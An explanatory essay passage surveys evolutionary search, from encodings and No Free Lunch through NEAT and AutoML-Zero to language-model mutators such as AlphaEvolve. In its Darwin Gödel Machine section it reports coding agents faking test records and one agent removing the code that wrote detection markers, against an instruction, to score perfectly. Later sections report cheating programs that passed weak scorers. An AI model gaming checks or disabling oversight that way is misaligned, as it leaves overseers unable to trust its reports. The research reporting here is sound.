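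Novelty search has this problem too. Lehman and Stanley's formula measures how new a behaviour is, not how interesting it is. In a maze, the search can go on forever finding robots that stop at slightly different points, and they admit that a human observer would find the result underwhelming.

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), one recent attempt to keep such worlds going, uses a language model to set new goals. Google's Gemma 3 generates a target in words, starting from a phrase such as "an extraterrestrial life", and the system adjusts a simulation to match it before Gemma 3 generates another. A second model measures novelty by comparing each image with earlier ones. Gemma 3 received only the most recent target, which increased the variety from one round to the next. But according to the paper, this may be a drawback for anyone who wants stages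 that build on one another, which is how complex things have to develop.

*TerraLingua* (2026) objects that prompting a model to explore builds an explicit agenda into the search. It instead puts language-model agents into a shared world without a set objective and studies what they do. This removes the score, but the agents bring whatever they learned from human writing, so their world, unlike Tierra, doesn't start from nothing.

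Others have kept their systems simple. *Genesis* (2026) is a platform for studying what happens without any fitness function, and which parts of a system then keep evolution going. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) looks for minimal models in which complexity can grow. In Hiroki Sayama's original version, a hash function assigned an essentially arbitrary fitness to groups of particles of any size. Groups can always get larger, so the search can't run out of new things to score, but the scores are unrelated to anything a person would want.

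Researchers can't easily say whether any of these attempts has succeeded, because they don't agree on what success would be. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds no full consensus on a definition and notes that some proposed measurements make sense only in Avida. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) reviews a 2024 proposal that judges a system by whether an observer finds its products both new and learnable, then offers its own definition. *TerraLingua* raises the deeper problem that most definitions require researchers to decide in advance what to measure, while a truly open-ended system would produce kinds of novelty that nobody had thought to measure.

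## The encoding: where the designer's knowledge enters

The peaks and plateaus of a fitness landscape depend on both the score and which candidates are neighbours. Two candidates are neighbours if a single variation turns one into the other, so the designer shapes the landscape by choosing how to store and vary candidates.

### One thermostat, two codes

Suppose a search has to find the threshold for a thermostat. The thermostat reads the temperature on a scale from 0 to 15 and turns on the heater when the reading is below the threshold. The right threshold is 8, and a candidate's score is how many of the 16 possible readings it responds to correctly. The computer stores the threshold as four bits, and a mutation flips one of them.

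The bits could be ordinary binary or Gray code, in which consecutive numbers always differ in exactly one bit.

| Threshold | Binary | Gray code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0110 | 0101 | 14 |
| 7 | 0111 | 0100 | 15 |
| 8 | 1000 | 1100 | 16 |
| 9 | 1001 | 1101 | 15 |

In binary, 7 is a false peak. Flipping one of its bits gives 15, 3, 5 or 6, which all score lower, and reaching 8 takes four flips at once. In Gray code, going from 7 to 8 takes one flip, and there are no false peaks because the next threshold up or down is always one flip away.

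Gray code also makes a good thermostat harder to break. Suppose a thermostat works if it makes at most one mistake, so that 7, 8 and 9 all work. Each has four possible flips. In binary, 2 of these 12 flips lead to another working thermostat, and in Gray code 4 of them do.

The gap can be far larger with 20 bits, which encode about a million thresholds. With Gray code, a search can flip each bit once, from left to right, keep the flips that raise the score, and reach the right threshold after 21 evaluations. If the designer instead shuffles the codes among the thresholds at random, the thermostats and their scores stay the same, but the codes one bit away from a good code no longer tend to be good. Any search for the right threshold then needs about 524,000 evaluations on average.

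### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved something similar for all possible scores. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of score values, and consider every fitness function f that assigns one of the values to each candidate. Then for any two search methods A and B, and any number m of evaluations,

```
sum over all f of  P(scores seen | f, m, A)
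    =  sum over all f of  P(scores seen | f, m, B)
```

"Scores seen" stands for any particular sequence of m scores, where m counts only tests of new candidates. Any measure of success computed from those scores, such as the best one so far, has the same average for every method. On that average, evolution does no better than random guessing, and a method that moves toward lower scores finds high scores as often as one that moves toward higher scores.

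A case with four candidates and scores of 0 or 1 shows why. There are 16 possible fitness functions. The first candidate a method tests scores 1 under eight of them, whichever candidate it is. The second scores 1 under four of the other eight. Every method therefore finds a candidate that scores 1 within two evaluations under 12 of the 16 functions. The first score doesn't help the method choose the second candidate, because the eight functions consistent with that score include each combination of scores for the other three candidates once.

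A method that beats guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others, so its success depends on how well it fits the problem. Evolution may still beat guessing on the problems people have. Nearly all possible fitness functions are noise, with no pattern linking one candidate's score to another's, but engineers don't pick their problems at random from all the possible ones.

Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the theorem applies to a smaller set of equally likely fitness functions exactly when shuffling any member's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set, as with the shuffled thermostats. Realistic sets almost never meet this condition. If a score can't jump from its lowest value to its highest between neighbouring candidates, for example, many of the shuffled versions are missing, and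 some methods are better than others.

But this doesn't tell an engineer which method to use. Wolpert and Macready point out that a problem's structure helps only if someone knows what it is and builds it into the search. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes the same point in reply to people who dismiss the theorem because real problems are unevenly distributed. The thermostat's scores are perfectly regular whichever code the computer uses, but only Gray code lets the search exploit that regularity through mutation. An engineer could instead find a good encoding by trial and error, but she would still have to think of encodings worth trying.

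### Program trees

Friedberg's machine changed single instructions, and nearly every change left a program that didn't work. John Koza, a former student of Holland's, stored programs as trees instead. The program x × x + y has the plus sign at the top, one branch holding x × x and another holding y. To recombine two programs, the computer swaps a branch of one with a branch of the other. Swapping x × x with the first branch of sin(x) − 3 gives sin(x) + y and x × x − 3, and both run.

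According to the book *Out of Control*, Koza used about a dozen building blocks and between 500 and 10,000 trees, and usually had a decent program after about 50 generations. He had to choose blocks that could each accept any other's output. Ordinary division fails when the divisor is zero, for example, so he used a version that returns 1 in that case.

A designer who uses program trees assumes that a branch useful in one program will often be useful in another. The results also depend on which blocks the designer lists. Koza evolved a formula to sort about 200 points by which of two intertwined spirals they belong to. The winning formula sorts every point correctly and uses the sine function repeatedly. Sine rises and falls in a repeating cycle, so it suits a shape that keeps winding round a centre, and it was available because Koza had put it on the list. Addition and multiplication alone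 give only polynomials, which would need a great many terms to follow the same curves.

### Networks that start small

Recombination is harder with neural networks. Suppose two networks each have three hidden nodes (nodes between the inputs and the outputs) that do the same three jobs, but one stores them in the order A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. A child that takes its first two nodes from the first parent and its last from the second gets A, B, A and can't do job C. Ten hidden nodes can be stored in 3.6 million different orders.

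Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), solved this with a method called NEAT. It works like this:

1. Every network begins with its inputs wired directly to its outputs and no hidden nodes.
2. A mutation can change the strength of a connection, add a connection, or put a new node in the middle of an existing one. The new node at first passes its signal on almost unchanged, so the network behaves much as it did before.
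3. Each new connection gets a serial number, which its descendants inherit. When two networks recombine, the computer lines up the connections with the same number, so it doesn't confuse one job with another.
4. Networks compete mainly with others of similar structure. A new node often lowers the score at first, and this gives the search time to adjust the connections around it.

NEAT assumes that small networks are a good place to start looking, and that a complicated solution can grow out of a simple one that already works. A later paper on the method, *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, states the second assumption explicitly: adding to a working network is likely to preserve what it can already do. This is reasonable for many control tasks, but it doesn't help when building on the best simple network leads away from the best complicated one.

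Starting small also doesn't make the results original if the parts are familiar. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) applied a NEAT-style search to pipelines of small language models that write code. The completed runs repeatedly produced simple pipelines, mostly ones people had already designed, such as writing a program, running it and then repairing it. Perhaps people had already found the best designs, but a search whose parts are a writer, a runner and a repairer also has few other designs to try.

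### Rules that draw networks

NEAT stores every connection separately, which becomes impractical for large networks. HyperNEAT, which Stanley and two colleagues introduced in 2009, instead stores a rule for computing them. The designer gives each node a position in space. For every pair of nodes, the computer feeds their positions into a small network, which outputs the strength of their connection. NEAT evolves this small network. Its nodes can compute waves and bell curves, so it easily produces patterns that repeat or are symmetrical.

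Suppose a row of 1,000 inputs faces a row of 1,000 outputs, with a million possible connections. The rule "connect nodes whose positions differ by at most 1" creates 2,998 of them. A single mutation that changes the 1 to a 2 adds another 1,996. An encoding that listed each connection would need 1,996 mutations to do the same. But the list could delete one connection from the middle of the row in a single mutation, while the rule would need an awkward exception.

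HyperNEAT therefore assumes that the task has a geometry, that the same pattern is useful in many places, and that the designer has laid out the nodes to reflect this. These assumptions usually hold for images, since neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would preserve all the information but remove the compact rule's advantage.

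### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) is the strongest attempt to leave out the designer's knowledge. The Google team wanted evolution to find entire machine learning methods, starting from empty programs.

Each candidate has three parts. "Setup" prepares a small memory, "Predict" guesses the label of an example, and "Learn" receives the correct label and can change the memory. The computer runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn on the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on new ones to measure accuracy. The parts can use 65 operations, which the researchers chose by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. The list has no derivatives, so a program that learns by gradient descent has to compute the slope from more basic operations. A mutation adds or removes an instruction, randomises one whole part, or changes a detail of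 one instruction.

Good programs are very rare in this space. The team first searched for programs that learn to fit a straight-line relationship, one of the simplest tasks in statistics. About one in 10 million random programs did as well as a standard hand-written method, and only one in a trillion did on a slightly harder version. Good programs must be even rarer in the full space, because for these measurements the researchers allowed only the operations a solution needs and fixed the length of each part to match known solutions. Evolution was about 5 times as efficient as random search on the easier task, and Real and Liang (2020) report in a blog post that it was up to tens of thousands of times as efficient.

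Evolution also rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each connection in a layered network affects the error. That run had a lot of help. The labels came from a neural network of the same design, the number of instructions was fixed, and the search could use only operations that appear in such networks: three for Setup, three for Predict and eight for Learn. The number of tasks also mattered. When every candidate faced a single task, evolution wrote the right connection strengths into the program, but with up to 100 tasks, each needing different strengths, it produced a way to learn them.

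The main experiments had fewer restrictions. The tasks were to distinguish two kinds of object in tiny photographs, or two handwritten digits, and Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations. In a competition entry, Real and colleagues wrote that a single experiment evaluated a trillion programs. The first successes were simple formulas with fixed numbers. A flawed form of gradient descent came next, and then a correct one. Later programs added random noise to the inputs, multiplied inputs together, scaled every gradient to the same length, and made predictions with the sum of all the weights they had held during training. Researchers had already invented a version of each of these techniques.

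In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a simple two-layer network on tasks the search had not used. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on full-size photographs, against 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear method. This is an achievement for a search that began with nothing, but Real and Liang acknowledged that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

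### What was still human in AutoML-Zero

The school-curriculum rule is less neutral than it sounds, because the list includes multiplying a table of numbers (a matrix) by a row of them (a vector), which is most of what a layer of a neural network does. With 16 inputs and 16 outputs, that one instruction performs 256 multiplications and 240 additions. The prediction step of the rediscovered network takes only three instructions, whereas a search restricted to arithmetic on single numbers would have had to get hundreds right.

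The three-part frame contains knowledge too. It specifies that a candidate learns from labelled examples, one at a time, and sees each label only after guessing. Real and colleagues acknowledge that such choices also implicitly bias the search. It couldn't find techniques that use several examples at once, and without loops it had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately.

The search procedure also needed improvement. In a comparison that used a shorter list of operations, none of 30 runs of the basic method beat a plain neural network. The team then let computers exchange programs, skipped programs that behaved like earlier ones, mixed in the handwritten digits and stopped poor candidates early. With all four changes, 53% of runs beat the neural network.

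People also had to understand some of the evolved programs. A learning method usually has a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Some programs calculated theirs from an unrelated quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the small tasks, and they did badly on larger ones. The researchers had to read the code, find the unrelated quantity and replace it with a number they could tune. Hillis could use a sorting network without knowing why it worked because a computer could check it on every input that mattered. These programs had to work on problems outside the tests, so the researchers could not rely on testing alone.

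### After AutoML-Zero

The best-known successor got a practical result by putting much of the human knowledge back. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) kept ordinary neural networks, supplied the gradients, and searched only for the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They chose 45 mathematical functions as building blocks and started every candidate as AdamW, the rule that most developers already used. This was a valuable head start, since the best of more than 2 million random programs they tried was still much worse than AdamW.

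The search led to Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the recent direction of its gradient. Lion raised the accuracy of some image models by up to 2%, and Google adopted it for predicting clicks on search advertisements, though on some large language datasets its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant. Each search evaluated only 20,000 to 30,000 programs, compared with AutoML-Zero's trillion, but one evaluation could take 20 minutes on a specialised chip, while AutoML-Zero's took less than a thousandth of a second. Starting from human work, the search still found something new and useful, whereas AutoML-Zero started from nothing and mostly rediscovered what people knew.

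Even with that start, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) excluded such searches from its experiments as too inefficient. Reinforcement learning usually needs a simulation for every evaluation, so 30,000 evaluations take a lot of computation.

Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, stayed closer to the original idea. They evolved programs to keep a simulated four-legged robot walking when one leg suddenly failed, and succeeded where two standard kinds of neural network did not. Evolution built the programs from basic mathematical operations, but the researchers also let each program contain up to six separate functions and switch them on under certain conditions. Evolution determined the content and number of these functions. This suits a robot that needs one way of walking before a leg breaks and another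 afterwards. The researchers also designed a scoring rule that rewarded walking at a steady one metre per second and gave zero to robots that survived by standing still.

*RecRSI* (2026) traces a line from AutoML-Zero's mathematical operations to systems in which language models write the candidate programs. Those models add a great deal of human knowledge, but the way people pose the problem still matters. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, with two much simpler ways of using the same family of models. The simplest is to generate many programs independently and keep the best. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each, this equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. The other method, in which the model is also given some earlier programs that ran, equalled or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve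 had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily change.

The goal of one of the nine problems is to make a certain bound as low as possible. All the methods improved the known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem by hand, so that the search covered a wider class of functions and could improve them more easily. Every method then reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large. Expert advice in the instructions also helped. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best known result in all three runs with hints about good arrangements, and in one of three runs without them.

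### What the designer still has to know

A good encoding lets people understand less about the product, but they have to put more understanding of the problem into the encoding. The designer of a HyperNEAT network for images has to know that nearby pixels belong together, but she doesn't have to know how to recognise a cat. Chen and colleagues didn't have to think of Lion's rule before the search found it, but they had to know a training rule's inputs and outputs, which functions were worth combining, and where to start. Such knowledge is easy to spot in Hillis's copied exchanges, because he listed them, but easy to overlook in a matrix multiplication on a list of "basic" operations.

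A designer could try to avoid this problem by evolving the encoding too. That can work, but it requires a second encoding to represent and vary the first, and choosing the second raises the same problem. Wolpert and Macready also proved that no search method outperforms another when results are averaged over all possible distributions of problems. Our world is only one of those distributions, so a search could still succeed if the outermost encoding happened to suit it. People know enough about the world to choose a suitable encoding for images, but for general intelligence they would need either luck or knowledge of which changes make a slightly intelligent program slightly more intelligent.

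## Language models as the source of variation

Most of the searches described so far change their candidates by rules written in advance, such as flipping a bit or swapping two branches of a tree. Whoever wrote the rules had to guess which kinds of change would be useful. Large language models are much better at proposing useful changes because they have been trained on a great deal of human-written code. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used them in place of random mutation.

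### Why random edits break programs

This short program averages a list of numbers:

```
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The program crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. Adding the line `if not numbers: return 0` fixes this. The line has six parts, counting the colon. A mutation that inserts six parts, each picked at random from a list of 50, would write it about once in 16 billion attempts. Selection can't help build the line one part at a time either, because a program with half the line doesn't run and scores lower than the original. Koza's program trees avoid such crashes, but most swaps between trees still produce nonsense.

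In a larger program, an edit can also break distant code. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolved the rules that reinforcement-learning systems use to update their parameters from experience. Such a rule is a whole training procedure whose parts pass data to one another, so a small change to one part can leave another without the data it needs. They report that minor edits brought no meaningful improvement and often made training unstable, so they had a language model rewrite one complete component at a time.

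In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Gordon and colleagues proposed using a language model to mutate programs. They trained a model on commits, the records of programmers' changes to files. Each commit contains the old code, the change and a short message describing it, so the model learned what people change as well as what finished code looks like.

Researchers took a working parity program, which checks whether an odd number of four bits are 1, put up to five bugs in it, and counted how often a single mutation repaired everything. With ordinary random mutation, the success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and no attempt repaired all five. When a language model made the mutations, the success rate dropped noticeably only at the fifth bug. The model's prompt helped by describing the change as a bug fix. Its training data also probably included many similar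 programs, because checking parity is a common exercise.

In the main experiment, the model rewrote short Python programs that each describe a two-dimensional walking robot made of masses and springs. Combined with MAP-Elites, it produced hundreds of thousands of programs for working robots. Its original training had not included robots of this kind, so it had no designs to copy, but it had learned how people write and modify Python.

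### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It evolves files with hundreds of lines of code, using thousands of samples from a language model. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve in the traditional terms of evolutionary algorithms, with the language model supplying the mutations and the user supplying the fitness function.

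The user also supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate the cycle with a program that trains a neural network to recognise images:

1. The system picks a parent from its stored population, along with other good programs for inspiration. In the example, the parent's network labels 86.2% of images correctly and the other program's labels 79.6%.
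2. It assembles a prompt from the code and scores of both programs. The user can add equations, advice or research papers. The prompt asks for an idea that draws on expert knowledge of machine learning.
3. The language model answers with a short explanation and a list of replacements, each giving some old lines and the new lines to put in their place. Here it increases the network from three blocks to six and changes the training rule from Adam to AdamW.
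4. The system applies the replacements and runs the user's scoring function. It can begin with a small, cheap test and continue to harder ones only if the program does well.
5. The new program and its scores go into the archive, where later cycles can use them. The archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", separate populations that evolve side by side so that one good program doesn't take over everywhere.

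A competent engineer might well try the same edit first. The model's explanation is that AdamW is generally the better choice, which is common advice, whereas a random mutation would be no more likely to produce "AdamW" than any other word.

Novikov and colleagues used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Relatively few candidates are useless, so the system can spend about 100 hours of computing on a single evaluation. AutoML-Zero could not have spent that long on each of its trillion evaluations.

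### What AlphaEvolve found

Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, which is how Strassen's method extends to larger sizes. Among methods that do, this was the first improvement in 56 years. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known counts for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

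AlphaEvolve evolved a program that uses gradient descent to search for multiplication methods, rather than editing a method directly. It started from a standard version, and over 15 mutations the program gained random noise to help it explore, a penalty that pushes its numbers towards whole and half values, and several other techniques. The resulting program found the method with 48 multiplications.

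For Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing which machine should run a new job:

```
score(machine) = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job would take half of each on one machine, and 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory on another. The first machine scores −3 and the second −5.25, so the job goes to the first. On the second, the job would have left little memory free and much of the processor capacity unused. This rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

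Another evolved program sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the whole training by 1%. Novikov and colleagues estimate that this replaced several months of engineering work, though Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement from the same week, states that such work usually takes weeks.

The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, where the previous record was 592. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries, and advised the team on how to pose them.

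Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system had also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, cutting errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The system had raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%, and had designed quantum-processor circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones.

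In mathematics, it raised lower bounds on several Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(3, 13) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either three who all know one another or 13 who are all strangers. The Znews report *Google gây sốc* lists five bounds that each rose by one, including R(3, 13) from 60 to 61 and R(4, 15) from 158 to 159. The old bounds had stood for 6 to 20 years.

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. The customer provides a baseline algorithm and a goal (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) thinks that language models get too much of the attention, and that nearly all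 the published results depend on a very well designed search environment.

Novikov and colleagues tested how much evolution matters. In one version, they gave the language model the same starting program every time, instead of good programs from earlier cycles. With the same computing budget, this version did worse at both matrix multiplication and packing spheres. But the comparison was weak because the model had to make every improvement in one step from a simple program, while the winning matrix program needed 15 steps. A stronger comparison would have the model write complete programs from scratch, using the money saved on short prompts for more attempts.

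### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve some outside problem. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied the same loop to the program that does the editing. The candidates are coding agents, programs that let a language model read files, run commands and change code. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

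In each cycle, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A language model reads the records of a task the agent failed and suggests an improvement. The agent makes this change to its own code, and the new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even with a low score, because a weak agent may lead to a better one.

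After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included viewing selected lines instead of a whole file, and generating several solutions before picking one. The system did worse when Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest agent, or when they stopped the editing agent from improving.

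The agent's language model stayed the same throughout. The search improved how the agent used the model, and the new tools also helped when the agent ran on other models. But newer models have since passed 50% on SWE-bench with much simpler agents, so a better model can replace a good deal of evolved code.

One agent also gamed a check for faked tool use. Some agents had written fake records of tests they never ran, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. They measured progress with special markers in the logs that showed when an agent had really used a tool. The agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector then found no faked tool use, but the agent had not solved the problem.

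### Successors that waste fewer attempts

Every cycle requires a call to a language model and a test of the result, so later systems mostly try to waste fewer cycles. ShinkaEvolve (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) discards proposed programs that are too similar to ones it already has, without testing them. It also learns which of several language models to call most often. In at least one case, it reached a record solution after only about 150 samples. The open-source system CodeEvolve (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

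Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SEAEVO*, tried to fix a different kind of waste, in which a search keeps refining an exhausted idea. This can happen because an archive of programs and scores doesn't show when two programs that look different use the same idea. Their system stores a written description of each program's strategy and groups similar strategies together. Each request for a new program includes two strategies from the archive, one from the parent's group and one from another. Where possible, the system chooses strategies that succeed in cases where the parent fails. Every ten generations, a language model reviews the archive and lists which ideas are still improving, which have stalled and which nobody has tried.

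Adding this to existing systems improved their results on four computer-systems tasks by an average of 20.6%. It is hard to judge how much of that improvement is real, because two of the tasks, Prism and transaction scheduling, come from a benchmark in which Oved and colleagues found that the scorers accept programs that skip most of the work. A search that explores more strategies may also find more of these programs.

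### How much evolution adds at equal cost

When Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling, they had only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading a single run can be. They compared three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks with the same language model. Each system had 40 independent runs of 200 steps on each task, so it proposed 8,000 programs per task.

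The ranking of the systems depended on the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply to many places, EvoX ranked last when each system had one run and first when each kept the best of 40 runs. The best way to divide a budget into runs also differed between systems. With a tenth of the full budget on Prism, a task about distributing language models among processors, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. A published ranking based on one long run of each system may therefore be wrong about which system is best.

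Oved and colleagues compared token costs to test whether evolution beats independent sampling. A token is a word or part of a word, and companies usually charge for language models by the token. One proposal in an evolutionary search uses between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains earlier programs. An independent sample uses 4,000 to 6,000, because the prompt contains only the task. A budget of 30 million tokens is therefore enough for roughly 1,000 evolutionary proposals or 6,000 independent samples. Earlier studies had mostly let both methods generate the same number of programs, which gave evolution about six times as many tokens.

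Oved and colleagues removed programs that cheated, then repeated the comparison with the same number of tokens for evolution and sampling. The table gives evolution's best score divided by sampling's, so 1.00 is a tie. Each range covers the three systems.

| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
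| Circle packing | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Prism | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution had a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that a good solution to this problem can keep improving through many small edits. On the other four tasks, a program written from scratch is almost as good as an evolved one and costs much less.

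They say evolution's published advantage is often an artifact of how budgets are counted, but their own table points more to cheating. After they removed the programs that cheated, evolution's average lead was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens. Equal token budgets are fairer, but they changed the results much less than checking the winning programs for cheating, which erased nearly all of AdaEvolve's fivefold lead in transaction scheduling.

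A lead of a few percent can also matter a great deal. In circle packing, AlphaEvolve raised the record for the sum of the circles' radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358, an increase of less than 0.1%. A solution 4% worse than the new record totals about 2.53, well below the old one. Someone who wants a decent program should probably just sample, but someone trying to break a record may need evolution even when the two methods score within a few percent of each other.

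Evolution's measured leads over sampling are probably too low, because the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison stopped, while sampling had nearly levelled off. The main results come from one model, GPT-5 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same pattern on the two mathematical tasks, but results from a third model showed that the size of the lead also depends on the model.

### Reasoned experiments

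If a language model knows as much about programming as it seems to, it might do better by reasoning like a scientist than by taking part in an evolutionary search. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that works this way. At each step, it states a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes a program, tests it and explains any difference from the prediction. The task was to find the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. The score measures how well a program distinguishes real binding sequences from decoys, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent wrote a program that scored 0.842 across 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster.

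Smith then tested whether the scientific method was responsible for the result. He compared ten versions of the loop, most of them with some component removed, and ran each one ten times for 15 steps. He also drew about 200 independent programs from the same model, GLM-4.7, using two different prompts, and calculated the expected best of 15 draws. On the small test set used during the search, the expected best was about 0.85, while the full scientific method averaged 0.79 and used over seven times as many tokens. Seven of the ten versions did not clearly beat the independent draws from either prompt.

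The simplest version did best, with 0.89. Its prompt contained only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and the previous attempt, so it was close to an evolutionary search with a population of one. It used no more tokens than the independent draws, which makes its result good evidence that improving earlier programs can help.

But the advantage disappeared on real DNA that had not been used in the search. The best program from the simplest loop scored 0.874, the best from the full scientific method 0.877, and the best independent draw 0.876. Programs from OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve scored between 0.85 and 0.86. One run of CodeEvolve with some extra text in its prompts reached 0.882, but repeat runs did not match it.

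Smith concludes that all these methods extract what the model already contains, and that none reliably goes beyond it. He tested only one task and one fairly modest model, and he didn't match the evolutionary systems' costs to those of simple sampling. Still, the results show that a search can improve its score substantially while finding nothing that simple sampling would have missed.

### What makes a good mutator

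The choice of language model can matter more than the evolutionary loop around it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, put 15 models into the same loop on eight tasks, including finding short routes between cities and writing rules for packing bins. Each model ran twice on each task, for 30 generations of 10 new candidates each.

Models that gave better answers without any search usually finished with better results. But some models with nearly the same initial ability finished with very different results. The successful ones made frequent small improvements and stayed near good solutions, while the others moved widely among possible solutions, occasionally found something better and then stopped improving. How often a run set a new best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's initial ability did.

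That finding is partly circular, since a run can't reach a high score without improving. The researchers therefore also mixed models with different tendencies in the same search, and the results changed as their account predicts. The study doesn't compare evolution with sampling given equal resources, and its models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old by the standards of late 2026.

More surprisingly, unusual candidates raised the chance of an improvement only when the search stayed close to good solutions. A language model can always do something new without learning anything, like a robot in Lehman and Stanley's maze when the outer walls are removed.

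### New algorithms from known parts

Sygkounas and colleagues tried to force their search to find something unfamiliar by banning several standard mechanisms of reinforcement learning, including training an agent on its own estimates of future reward. Each candidate had to train agents from scratch in five simulated environments, five times each. One generation took about 30 hours on four graphics chips, and each search lasted ten generations.

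The same loop gave very different results with different language models. Fitness, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.65 to 0.69 with GPT-5.2 but 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude Opus 4.5. The two best rules, both from GPT-5.2, were competitive with standard methods overall. One scored 248 at making a simulated swimmer move forward, compared with 95 for the best standard method. The same rule scored 1,604 on a two-legged walker, compared with 4,595 for the best standard method.

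Both rules learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that these are new combinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new kinds of rule. They attribute this partly to the space they searched and partly to the limits of the language model. AutoML-Zero had to rediscover known techniques by trial and error, whereas a language model has them from the start. The search therefore needs far less computation, but it is probably also biased towards ideas that people have already had.

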